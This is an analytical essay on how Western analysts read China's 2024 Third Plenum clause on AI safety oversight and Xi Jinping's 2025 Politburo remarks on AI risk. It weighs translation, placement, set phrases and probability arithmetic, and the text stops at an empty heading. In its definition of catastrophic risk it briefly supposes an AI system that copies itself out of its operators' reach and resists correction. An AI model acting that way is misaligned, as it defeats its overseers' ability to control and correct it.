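# How Western analysts read China's 2024 Third Plenum and 2025 Politburo study session on AI risk

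## The two documents and the disagreement about them

On 18 July 2024 the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (CPC, or CCP in much English writing) adopted a reform plan for the years to 2029. One clause of the official English version, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), commits the Party to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". On 25 April 2025 the Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo, its inner circle of some two dozen officials, that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported these words in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), its account of the closed meeting. Analysts have disagreed ever since about how much significance to give the two statements.

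The concern reading is the view that China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously and that the two statements show it. The Central Committee put its call for AI oversight beside measures on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with generative AI and online opinion elsewhere. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, inferred from this placement that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. Nine months later, Xi called the risks "unprecedented" and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 meeting that Chinese leaders had not described AI risk in that way before. Scott Singer, in the same forum, considered it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?*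 (2024) made the boldest claim, that Xi's statement at the plenum was his "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". "Doomers" here are people who believe that unchecked AI could destroy humanity.

The development-first reading is the view that the safety language is routine and that the documents are about growth, self-reliance and political control. Its supporters can point to how little of the text concerns AI safety. The 2024 plan has about 300 reform measures, and Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, counted four mentions of AI. Apart from the one on safety, they concern strategic industries, the management of generative AI and cooperation abroad. Xinhua's headline for the 2025 meeting is about self-reliance, applications and "orderly development". Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was struck in the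 DigiChina forum by how closely Xi's reported remarks matched earlier Party messaging. She found no mention in them of large language models or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental work. People who hold this reading don't have to think the leaders insincere, since an official can mean a sentence about safety and still regard it as customary to include.

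Few of the analysts hold either view without qualification. Singer's remarks open with China's drive to speed up AI adoption, and Sheehan thought China's leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States as about safety.

### Who wrote what, and with what authority

The Party has 100.3 million members, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). A Central Committee of 205 members is at the top. The Politburo, drawn from that committee, had 23 members in April 2026. Seven of them form the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest decision-making body. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, which holds at least one a year. The third plenum of each five-year term customarily deals with economic reform, and the one in 1978 began the policy of "Reform and Opening Up".

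The smaller bodies lead the larger one. The Politburo chose the subject of the July 2024 meeting (the Third Plenum), and Xi explained the draft to the Central Committee on the Politburo's behalf. His explanation takes up the first pages of Jishou University's *党委理论学习中心组学习资料* (2024), a reading packet that its propaganda office compiled within days of the text's release, which gives some idea of how far down such documents are distributed.

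The plenum adopted a resolution, a text that commits the whole Party to a direction. (Many specialists translate its Chinese title as "Decision"; it is called "the Resolution" here.) A drafting group prepared it, according to *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a client note from the consultancy Hutong Research. According to Science and Technology Daily's front-page report, *紧紧围绕推进中国式现代化进一步全面深化改革* (2024), a deputy director of the Party's Central Policy Research Office told the official press conference that the Resolution was the most important result of the meeting. Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, placed plenum documents among the most authoritative indications of what the leadership thinks.

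The Party group of the national legislature hailed the Resolution as a "programmatic document", but many of its measures will need new or amended laws before they are legally binding, as NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) explains. The Central Committee named seven laws to enact or revise by 2029, none of which is an AI law.

After a plenum the Party also issues study guides, companion books that explain the text to members. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) announced five books of documents and guides from three official publishers less than a week after the meeting closed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers English material on two guides, which differ in who wrote them. CSIS's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee* describes a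 collection of essays by ministers and State Councillors, who rank above ministers. CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* is a set of questions and answers by teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department.

Ng said that Xi and other members of the Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. The Economist quoted a phrase about AI and "the fate of all mankind" from "the study guide", which Xi "is said to have personally edited", but did not give the book's title. The quotation is hard to assess without knowing which book it comes from, because a minister's essay, an unsigned answer from a publishing house and a passage that Xi personally revised deserve quite different weights.

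The 2025 statement came from a Politburo study session, where members hear an expert lecture on one subject and Xi then speaks. Sessions take place roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to the English version of Xinhua's account, and the only earlier one on AI was in October 2018. According to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Party staff choose the lecturer and shape the lecture to the leader's priorities. There can be as many as three rehearsals, and one professor spent more than three months preparing for a session in 2013. On this account, a session mostly serves to settle and broadcast views the leader already holds, though action sometimes follows. For instance, China's industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in guidance it issued two years later.

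No one in the system outranks Xi, so his remarks at a study session are a strong guide to priorities. But they are less specific as instructions than a resolution. The Central Committee set a 2029 deadline for its reform tasks, while Xinhua's account of the 2025 speech gives no deadline and names no responsible agency.

That account is a readout, the news agency's official summary of a closed meeting, and it is nearly all that outsiders have. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The Party did not release his lecture or the discussion that followed, and no full text of Xi's speech has surfaced. Xinhua gives even "unprecedented risks and challenges" in reported speech, without quotation marks. Full texts do sometimes come out later. Xi's speech to a January 2026 session, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026), set out plans for the industries of the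 future, and the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* printed it some months afterwards. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said in DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026 that outsiders "only got to see summaries" of the AI sessions.

This weakens any argument based on what the readout omits. Toner is right that AGI does not appear in it, but Zheng may have lectured on AGI at length, or not at all. Wagner and Zhou thought it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session dealt with risks from the most advanced models. The public record cannot settle either question. Toner herself allowed that the omission might reflect what the leaders wanted an outside audience to see.

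### Catastrophic risk and the word *anquan*

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen. An example of loss of control (失控) would be a system that copied itself out of its operators' reach and resisted correction. Some of China's most eminent scientists already think in these terms. Sheehan recounts that Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, co-wrote a 2023 paper with Western colleagues that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance. Chinese officials worry about unemployment, leaked personal data, politically unwelcome chatbot answers and dependence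 on American chips. None of these is catastrophic in this sense, and a leader could worry about all of them without considering catastrophic risk.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English suggests protection from accidents and malfunctions, and "security", which suggests protection from enemies. The Central Committee's words on AI oversight (the plenum clause), 建立人工智能安全监管制度, can therefore mean either "Establish a system to oversee AI safety" or "Establish a system to oversee AI security", and the grammar favours neither. The official English version uses "safety". *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), by two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses "security" for the same phrase and presents such a system partly as a way to release new sources of economic growth.

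The choice between translating *anquan* as "safe" or "secure" can mislead even careful readers who compare translations. Xi asked for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable in both 2018 and 2025. DigiChina, a translation and analysis project at Stanford University, rendered *anquan* as "secure" in 2018, while the contributors to its 2025 forum wrote "safe". Someone with only the English texts would think Xi's attention had moved from security to safety, although the Chinese word had not changed. Sheehan writes "safety/security" in ambiguous cases, which is awkward but accurate.

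### The people who read these texts

China specialists at think tanks have done most of the close reading. Singer and Sheehan (2025), both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy swings between control and growth as the leaders' estimate of China's technology and economy changes. If they are right, the date of a statement matters a good deal, because the plenum met before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the models that made it famous, and the study session came a few months after.

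The specialists who stress development disagree about its aim. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in DigiChina that China means to compete through the adoption of AI and is not racing toward AGI. By contrast, Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, concluded from Party policy documents and industry behaviour that the Party now regards AGI as attainable and necessary.

Concordia AI, which employs Ng and Zhou, is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety policy comes from its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia also convenes experts on AI deception and loss of control, so it takes part in the debate it reports on. That is no reason to discount its work, and its verdict on the 2025 readout was mixed. It saw the readout as a strong signal of attention from the top, but found its treatment of AI generic.

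Journalists brought the plenum clause to a wider audience. The Economist's article is the best-known example, and China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also said that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda.

Finally, AI safety writers, most of them in the United States and Britain, disagree over whether the West should race China to advanced AI or seek an agreement with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, gathered Chinese statements of concern in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Taking a warier view, the essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that a Chinese lead would probably mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover. Whether China's leaders fear catastrophe or merely talk about it matters in practice to both camps, because leaders who fear it would be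 more promising treaty partners.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that need separate answers.

The rank of the speaker, the novelty of the wording and the space given to AI risk all help show whether Chinese leaders are concerned about it, and they are the best evidence for the view that they are. The natural reply is Toner's point about continuity with past messaging.

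A person can accept that China's leaders are worried and still deny that rogue AI is what worries them. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute came close to this position in the 2025 forum. He thought the leadership probably did see an "existential threat", but that the threat was falling behind in AI under American export controls. Arcesati pointed out that "control", another common term in Chinese AI policy, may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

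Some analysts thought the leaders' concern about AI might lead to restraint, in the sense of giving up some speed or capability for the sake of safety. The Economist suggested that the plenum text might bring new restrictions on AI research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It took Xi's speech as a sign that the association's experts might be influencing the leaders' thinking and laying a foundation for regulation. Inferring restraint from concern, however, assumes that the leaders fear the technology more than they fear coming second in it. Sheehan doubted that assumption in 2024, citing a saying common among Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute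 expected Beijing to promote general AI while looking for new ways to govern it. A government might even hurry because it is afraid, preferring to control a dangerous system before a rival has one.

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers had taken the plenum clause as a hint that China would set up a safety institute with domestic duties such as testing. Writing just after the 2025 session, ChinaTalk's contributor could find no substantive result of the clause except CnAISDA, which seemed mainly a place for talking to foreigners. The contributor concluded that "actions, not words" would show whether the leaders were serious.

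## How to tell a set phrase from a signal in Party documents

Actions take years to show, so analysts have to judge the wording in the meantime. Much of the argument over the plenum clause and Xi's 2025 remarks is about whether they are boilerplate or a signal, and both sides use these terms loosely.

In *Slogans or Stance?*, Gong and Sun (2026) collected 80 speeches by heads of China's central state-owned enterprises and by the officials who supervise them. An annotator marked a paragraph as a slogan if it could move word for word into a different company's speech and still read naturally. By that rule, 74 of 170 paragraphs were slogans. Similarly, a passage counts as boilerplate here if it would still read naturally in another Party text with only the name of the subject changed.

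A signal is wording that leaders are more likely to use if they hold a certain view, or plan a certain action, than if they don't. Its strength is the ratio of the two likelihoods. Wording that leaders would use equally often either way is not evidence of the view or plan, however striking it sounds. A signal's strength also depends on what an analyst infers from it, since the same sentence can be good evidence that a ministry will write rules on AI but poor evidence that the Politburo fears human extinction.

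A passage can be both a set phrase and a signal. The plenum clause "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" is boilerplate in form, because "artificial intelligence" could be replaced with food, chemicals or lifts. But the decision to apply the phrase to AI may still be a signal.

Nor is a set phrase (*tifa*, 提法) the opposite of a signal. Howard Wang of RAND, an American research organisation, comes close to arguing the reverse. On the account in Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, leaders argue out a policy in internal documents, fix the outcome in a phrase, and publish the phrase so that officials know the line. A group planning political reform in 1986 debated for two days before it settled on "building a socialist democracy", which then went into the next Party congress report. Wang gives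 four marks of a set phrase:

- It expresses a political judgement, and officials repeat it verbatim.
- It can be traced to a leader or body with the authority to issue it.
- The Party distributes it to its organisations for study.
- It often names or reconciles two competing aims, as "integrated approach to development and security" does.

The plenum clause is authoritative and widely distributed, but it doesn't reconcile competing aims, and only later documents can show whether officials repeat it word for word. Analysts learn the most from a phrase when leaders first adopt it, and much less once every county office is reciting it.

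### What analysts look for

The most common test is whether the wording is new. Party officials treat a change of wording as a change of policy, and according to a 1978 People's Daily article quoted by Wang, a minute difference in a set phrase is "a massive difference in theory". Qian Gang likewise wrote in China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) that the Party always uses such phrases deliberately. But new wording can also describe existing policy. In *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation*, Pei (2022) found a marked change of tone in Xi's report to that year's Party congress, but judged that its passages on national security mostly formalised what the government was already doing. An analyst comparing Xi's 2018 and 2025 remarks on AI therefore has to check whether a phrase is new to Chinese policy or only to Xi's speeches.

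Specific wording is harder to move from one text to another, which is why Gong and Sun classed a named joint venture or a research programme with figures attached as substance. Counting keywords misses this difference. When they rewrote substantive passages in the style of slogans, a keyword-based score went up. Wording that looks specific can also be reused. Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is much more specific than earlier policy statements on AI, as ChinaTalk's contributor observed, but the same three measures would fit a speech on floods or epidemics. The Party keeps its highest-level phrases deliberately vague and leaves the detail to lower officials, so a lack of detail in a Central Committee text is weak evidence that its drafters were not serious.

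Where a phrase appears matters because drafters choose section headings and the order of tasks with care. The classic example is "political reform," which David Bandurski traced in China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022). The phrase had a section heading in the congress reports of 1987, 1997 and 2002, lost it in 2007, regained it in 2012, was mentioned once in 2017, and was absent in 2022. The long-term decline is clear, but an analyst who relied on the 2012 heading alone would have expected political reform just as Xi was taking power.

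The phrase had appeared in every congress report for thirty years, so readers had good reason to expect it in 2022, and its omission was worth noticing. Analysts have no such baseline for mentions of AGI in study session readouts, since only two sessions have dealt with AI.

Counting words is the easiest test and probably the worst. Analysts emphasized that *anquan*, which can mean "security" or "safety", appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017. But those totals include references to supply chains, workplace safety and international safety rules as well as national security. Counts of *minzhu*, "democracy", include "democratic centralism", a doctrine of Party control, and even a false match formed by the end of one word and the start of the next. China Media Project recommends counting whole phrases instead, and on that basis "national security" rose by 60%. The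 Central Party School's own newspaper warned in 2012 that word counts may lead people to assume an issue is unimportant because it is seldom mentioned. By the same reasoning, four mentions of AI among some 300 measures don't show that the Central Committee cared little about it. They show only that AI safety was not the plenum's main subject.

A speaker's seniority makes a statement more authoritative but not more revealing. In the People's Daily, editorials rank above commentators' articles, which rank above everything else. An article that an official signs in a city newspaper counts only as that official's view. Documents that the whole leadership approves rank highest, and even Xi can use language that they have not yet adopted. In 2014 he used three prominent speeches to try out slogans that gave security equal weight with development, which until then had come first. The Central Committee's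 2015 communiqué and the 2016 five-year plan still put development first. The leadership did not adopt "integrated approach to development and security" as common policy until 2020.

Wang reads the six-year gap as a sign of resistance among other leaders. That is plausible, but the record would look much the same if they had been waiting for the next five-year plan. As Wang admits, an analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi's proposal had stalled, because the gap became visible only after it ended.

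The remaining test is whether later documents repeat the phrase, and it worked well for this slogan. Chinese newspapers used the phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. Such counts partly measure obedience, because officials are expected to declare their position (*biaotai*, 表态) by repeating the leader's words. One local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a work report which left out the projects ordered from above was "not a good report". Party newspapers themselves complain of officials who declare support and then do nothing. A later text that gives an agency a duty, a budget or a deadline is better evidence than one that only quotes the phrase. Such evidence may also take a long time to appear. In December 2026 the plenum clause was less than two and a half years old, under half the time that Xi's slogan took.

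A phrase can do well on several of these tests and still mislead. At the 2013 Third Plenum, the Central Committee declared that markets would play a "decisive" role in allocating resources, rather than the "fundamental" role of earlier texts. The wording was new and deliberate, and it came from the top. Official accounts say that the drafting took 200 days and that Xi revised the text repeatedly. Many observers concluded that Xi was a market reformer, but he went on to oversee cautious reform of state enterprises and a state-led industrial policy. Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton, in ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics*, offered several explanations. Xi may have been sincere but too weak to carry out reform, the early statements may have expressed a consensus he did not share, or his views may have been contradictory all along. They argued that outsiders can't tell which,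 because they don't know whether an official text gives a leader's own opinion, a compromise or a tactical position. The 2024 plenum's clause on AI comes from the same kind of document.

Wang claims only "limited predictive power" for the study of set phrases and admits to having misread them too. Wang's example is an October 2022 Bloomberg article whose headline suggested that Xi might drop the "development first" slogan at the coming congress. Days later, Xi repeated the slogan in slightly altered form.

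### The sceptic's three kinds of sentence

An anonymous sceptic, commenting online on the plenum clause, proposed a blunter way to read such texts. On this view, a Party document mixes three kinds of material. Central points show what the leadership is actually thinking about. Performative points keep the Party's account of its own history coherent and give officials something to say. Truisms let officials prove later that they had thought of a subject. Only the central points guide action, and the padding also serves to make them hard for non-experts to find. The commenter tentatively placed the language on AI safety among the performative points and truisms, saying this judgement rested mostly on impressions. The disputed study-guide line about "the fate of all mankind" did not fit it.

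This description is believable. Anyone who has read a long government plan will recognise all three kinds of sentence, and *biaotai* gives Chinese officials an extra reason to write the second and third. But it is hard to tell which kind a given sentence is. The Central Committee listed AI beside biological hazards and natural disasters. The commenter concluded from this that the Party would not act strongly on any of them, while Sheehan concluded that it had large-scale dangers in mind. Each conclusion depended on a prior opinion about how seriously the Party takes the other items on the list. A reader who already believes that the leaders don't care about AI safety can dismiss every sentence on the subject as a truism, and then no text could change that reader's mind. A reader who believes they do care can make the same mistake by calling every such sentence central.

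To avoid circular reasoning, analysts would have to settle their rule for telling set phrases from signals before they knew the subject. They could give coders passages with the subject blanked out, and check separately which passages recur in earlier documents. They could then test the rule on an older text whose results are known, such as the 2013 plenum resolution. The rule would deserve some trust if the clauses that coders marked as central led to laws and spending more often than the others did.

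Gong and Sun's work suggests how hard it would be to tell set phrases from signals. They had an AI model separate substance from slogans and score the substance. If the scores captured what leaders really thought, they should differ more when a company changed its leader (24 pairs of speeches) than when the same leader spoke twice (five pairs). The difference was 1.09 standard deviations larger when the leader changed. After the researchers removed differences of personal style, that gap shrank to 0.43, which chance could easily produce with so few pairs. Roughly half of the apparent substance may have been manner of speaking. The model agreed with the human annotator, but this is weak evidence that the scores are valid, because both had been given the same rule.

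### Study sessions as predictors

Xi's 2025 remarks come from a long series of study sessions, which the Politburo has held regularly since December 2002, so analysts can ask how well the sessions have predicted policy. According to Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, the standard format is 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of discussion and 10 for the leader's closing remarks, although some of Xi's published speeches would have taken far longer to read out.

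Analysts disagree about whether the leaders learn anything from the sessions. Gore thought those under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, were closer to real study. An education official who lectured in 2006 recalled a heated discussion and believed it had led to more help for poor rural students. Gore thinks the sessions have become more a venue for "policy signalling or political charade" under Xi, and the ChinaTalk contributor likewise describes them as a way to broadcast settled views. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), a review of the 2025 meetings, describes the Politburo as using experts to get advice and refine its thinking as well as to align the Party. The months of rehearsal and vetting behind a lecture support Gore's view, but the leaders may still hear something new. Politburo members and Party offices can also propose subjects, so a session need not begin with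 a view of Xi's.

The usual example of a study session that led to policy is the 2019 one on blockchain, which ministry guidance quoted in 2021. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) records that ministries study speeches from these sessions that touch on their work, so the session clearly reached the officials concerned. But ministries routinely cite the leader, and they might have written guidance without the session.

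ChinaTalk's more dramatic example is a July 2023 study session on the governance of military affairs, which came before a purge that removed nine generals that December. This is weak evidence that study sessions predict events, because the Politburo would probably have held a military session that month whether or not a purge was coming. Gore's list has a military subject in late July every year from 2016 to 2020, just before the army's anniversary on 1 August, and CSIS records another on 30 July 2026.

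From 2017 to 2020, the Politburo under Xi held a study session on a technology about once a year: big data in December 2017, AI in October 2018, blockchain in October 2019 and quantum technology in October 2020. The 2018 session on AI may therefore have been just part of a rotation, but the second AI session, in 2025, is harder to explain that way.

These examples don't give a success rate. To calculate one, someone would have to take every session, decide in advance what counts as a result and how soon it must follow, and compare the subjects studied with similar subjects that the Politburo never studied. Sessions are frequent, and Chinese ministries issue policy on almost everything, so a determined reader could find a later document to match nearly any session. Hart went through all 151 sessions up to June 2021 but counted their subjects, not their results. Economics and finance fell from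 18 of Hu's 77 sessions to nine of Xi's 74, while security and military affairs rose from four to nine. Taken together, the subjects seem to follow the leader's priorities. But Saunders (2007) cautioned in *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* that they may be the issues that leaders want the public to believe are their main concerns.

### A worked example

The definition of a signal lends itself to arithmetic. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

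Suppose a reader starts out thinking it 30% likely that China's leaders are seriously concerned about catastrophic risk. Concerned leaders would use a certain phrase 90% of the time, and unconcerned leaders 60% of the time. Out of 100 imaginary leaderships, 30 are concerned, and 27 of those use the phrase. So do 42 of the 70 unconcerned ones. Once the reader has heard the phrase, the chance that the leaders are concerned is

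27 / (27 + 42) ≈ 39%.

Suppose the reader, still starting from a 30% chance that the leaders are concerned, instead sees a costly act, such as officials holding back a model that a Chinese company was ready to release. Concerned leaders would do this 50% of the time and unconcerned leaders 10%. Out of 100 leaderships, that makes 15 concerned and seven unconcerned ones that perform the act, so the chance of concern rises to 15/22, or about 68%. Concerned leaders are less likely to perform the act than to use the phrase, but the act is much stronger evidence because unconcerned leaders so rarely perform it. Seeing both the phrase and the act raises the chance to about 76%, provided that the two are linked only through the leaders' concern.

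The two readings differ mostly over the 60% estimate of how often unconcerned leaders would call AI's risks "unprecedented". If they would do so only 20% of the time, hearing the word raises the probability that the leaders are concerned from 30% to about 66%. If they would say it as often as concerned leaders do, the probability stays at 30%. An analyst could help settle the figure by collecting what the leaders said about the dangers of other technologies and checking how often strong language was followed by inaction.

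Counting every repetition of a phrase as fresh evidence can make a reader overconfident. Finding it in ten documents would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 96%, even if nine of the ten were officials repeating the first. If the phrase appears and no costly act follows after enough time for one to have happened, the estimate should fall to about 26%, slightly below its starting point.

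## The 2024 call for an AI safety oversight system

The plenum's call for AI oversight takes up half a sentence. The Resolution first promises to strengthen the cybersecurity system and then, in the Central Committee's official English translation, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese is a verb followed by a string of nouns, which Sheehan translated more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

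The official translators rendered *jianguan* (监管) as "oversight", but it is the ordinary Chinese word for what a banking or drug regulator does, which includes making and enforcing rules as well as watching. "Oversight" is weaker, and The Economist weakened it again by reporting a call for "monitoring AI safety". The official translators also added "to ensure", which turns a label into a statement of purpose. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and CSIS's English edition of *100 Questions*, one of the official study guides, uses both, with "a regulatory system for AI safety" in a heading and "an AI security regulatory system" in the sentence beneath it.

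The clause closes item 51 of the Resolution, and AI oversight is the only thing in that item that the drafters promise to institute. They promise to improve, refine, bolster or strengthen everything else. Science and Technology Daily reported that Tang Fangyu, the Party policy official who presented the Resolution to the press, said some of its measures improve on earlier reforms while others are newly proposed. The verb "institute" suggests that the AI clause is one of the new ones. Yet China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, most of them the work of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Apparently the drafters didn't think those rules amounted to an oversight system for AI safety, or they would have promised to improve it.

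### The argument from placement

Part XIII of the Resolution, on national security, has four items. AI comes under item 51, on "public security governance", where "public security" means the safety of the public, not the police. The item starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety and biosecurity, and ends with cybersecurity and AI. The other three items cover the national security system as a whole (item 50), social governance, meaning complaints, neighbourhood management, and law and order (item 52), and security in foreign affairs (item 53).

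Generative AI comes up eleven items earlier, in the part on culture. Item 40, on the internet, includes a promise to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The neighbouring sentences are about online public opinion and the protection of minors.

In August 2024, Sheehan inferred from this arrangement that the plenum clause is about large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or public health emergencies. Sheehan also thought one could say "with confidence" that the clause does not refer to the Party's worries about AI-generated content.

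The conclusion about content is the better supported of the two. If the drafters had seen AI chiefly as a threat to political order, they could have addressed it in items 40, 50 or 52. Their verbs also support this conclusion, since they wrote "improve" where content rules already existed and "institute" where they evidently saw a gap. China Media Project nevertheless read the two clauses together and presented the planned oversight system as being in line with the goal of managing generative AI. The Resolution's wording gives little support for that link. But the CAC supervises AI content, and a standards committee under it produced the first detailed framework for AI safety after the plenum, so officials could easily combine safety oversight with content control in practice. Sheehan's confidence is justified as a reading of the text, but less justified as a prediction of how regulators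 would apply it.

The claim about scale is weaker. Most workplace accidents and cases of unsafe medicine harm a few dozen people at most. The subjects of item 51 all involve harm to the public, but they range in size from a factory fire to a pandemic. A fault in a fleet of driverless taxis would fit the item as well as an engineered virus would. The drafters could therefore have placed AI there out of concern about catastrophic risk or about crashes and breakdowns.

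AI also shares its sentence with cybersecurity, which Sheehan found the Resolution vague about. A reader who gives that sentence the most weight could conclude that the drafters had stolen data and hacked models in mind. Or the order of topics may follow the division of work among agencies, with the emergency ministry handling disasters and workplace safety, the market and drug regulators handling food and drugs, and the CAC handling cybersecurity and AI. If so, we can infer from AI's position who was expected to handle it, but not much about how dangerous anyone thought it was.

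### Does a long list mean a low priority?

The Resolution contains more than 300 measures in 60 items, about five per item. The call for an AI safety oversight system takes up half a sentence in item 51, so it doesn't look like a priority. The anonymous online sceptic went further and expected the Party not to act strongly on any of the dangers listed in that item.

That expectation is doubtful. China has a ministry for emergencies and a national regulator for drugs. The Resolution's commitment on adapting to climate change is just as brief, a single sentence in item 49. Yet *100 Questions* reports that 24 province-level governments had issued adaptation plans by the end of 2023, and that 39 cities and districts were running pilot schemes. These official counts show that a short line in the Resolution can have a good deal of administration behind it, though they don't measure how well any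 city copes with a flood.

The sceptic could more safely argue that a place on the list doesn't prove high priority. This is right, and it counts against The Economist, which made much of the fact that AI appeared "alongside other big concerns". The problems listed with AI in item 51 indicate what kind of problem the drafters thought it was, but not how much they cared about any of them.

The study guide's choice of subjects is slightly better evidence. Its compilers had to explain more than 300 measures in only 100 questions, so most measures had to share a question or be left out. They gave AI oversight its own entry, although it takes up only half a sentence in the Resolution.

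That entry, number 97, gives three reasons for having an AI oversight system but hardly describes the system itself. It names no responsible agency, no law and no test that a developer would have to pass. Other entries are more specific. Entry 16, on why China must improve its social credit system, gives four reasons and then five measures, beginning with legislation. Entry 95, on national security, explains in turn how to improve laws, strategy, policy and early warning. The Resolution's general deadline of 2029 applies to AI oversight too, but an official could not have learned from the guide what to build.

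### The disputed study-guide passage

Entry 97 is also the source of the most quoted words in the dispute. The Economist reported that "the study guide" told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", and that AI would determine "the fate of all mankind". Both phrases match this entry and come from *100 Questions*, not from the ministers' essays in the *Guidebook*.

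Neither The Economist nor Ng gave a source for the claim that Xi helped edit the study materials, and CSIS's description of the book mentions no leader. The claim may be true of another volume or of the set as a whole, and even if Xi helped edit this book of 100 answers, he may not have worked on entry 97. The entry is best treated as an authorised explanation from two Party presses, written by unnamed people of unknown rank. It has some authority, but much less than Xi's own words would.

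The anonymous sceptic's more basic objection was that the line about growth sounded like one of Xi's usual remarks on economics and national security. Unless the guide was specifically about AI, the sceptic reasoned, the sentence was probably about the economy, and The Economist had misused it. The sceptic looked for the guide but could not find it.

The Chinese text settles most of this. The guide covers the whole Resolution, from housing to military reform, but entry 97 is about AI throughout. The disputed words belong to one long sentence that begins 以人工智能推进高质量发展, "to use AI to promote high-quality development". According to the compilers, China must:

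- learn from the human history of "development first, governance later";
- recognise and assess the safety risks of AI, which may be hard to foresee;
- give up 以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长, extensive growth at the expense of safety;
- regulate AI safety more strongly, and so govern the technology while developing it.

The Economist did quote a remark about AI, but the sceptic was right to notice that its wording came from economics. *Cufang zengzhang* (粗放增长), "extensive growth", is an economic term for growth that comes from putting in more labour, land and capital instead of using them better. Chinese officials have criticised it for years. "Uninhibited" is a poor translation, because in an article about people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, "uninhibited growth" suggests AI capabilities advancing unchecked. The compilers were warning against careless industrial expansion and applying the lesson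 to AI.

They also did not ask anyone to slow down. They proposed developing and governing AI at the same time, rather than developing first and governing later. They offered the whole sentence as part of their second reason for an oversight system, that high-quality development requires one. Zhang and Li argued similarly in January 2025. Supporters of the development-first reading can fairly point out that officials and scholars justified AI regulation to the Party partly by its benefits to the economy.

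The Economist wrote that because AI will determine humanity's fate, it must always be controllable. The Chinese sentence about mankind, 人工智能攸关全人类命运, is weaker, since *youguan* (攸关) means "bears on" or "is vital to" rather than "will determine". The Economist also added the link between the two ideas, which are in separate paragraphs of the guide. The demand for control repeats the wording about *anquan*, reliable and controllable AI that Xi had used since 2018. The sentence on mankind opens the third reason for an oversight system, that China should take part in global AI governance and lead it. The guide then mentions American safety standards, European regulation and Britain's AI safety summit. It ends by praising China's own proposals and objecting to "small yard, high fence", the American phrase for tight controls on a few key technologies.

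The wording was not new, either. The statement that AI governance "bears on the fate of all mankind" (攸关全人类命运) had already appeared in China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023. The end of entry 97, about keeping AI on a course that benefits human civilisation, also repeats the *Initiative* verbatim. The sceptic had found the line about mankind hard to explain away, and allowed that it would be some evidence of real concern if Xi meant it. Its origin makes it easier to explain, because the compilers needed a paragraph on diplomacy and took the language from a diplomatic text. Whoever chose the words in 2023 may have meant them, but their reappearance in the guide adds little evidence of concern.

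### Three analysts and one entry

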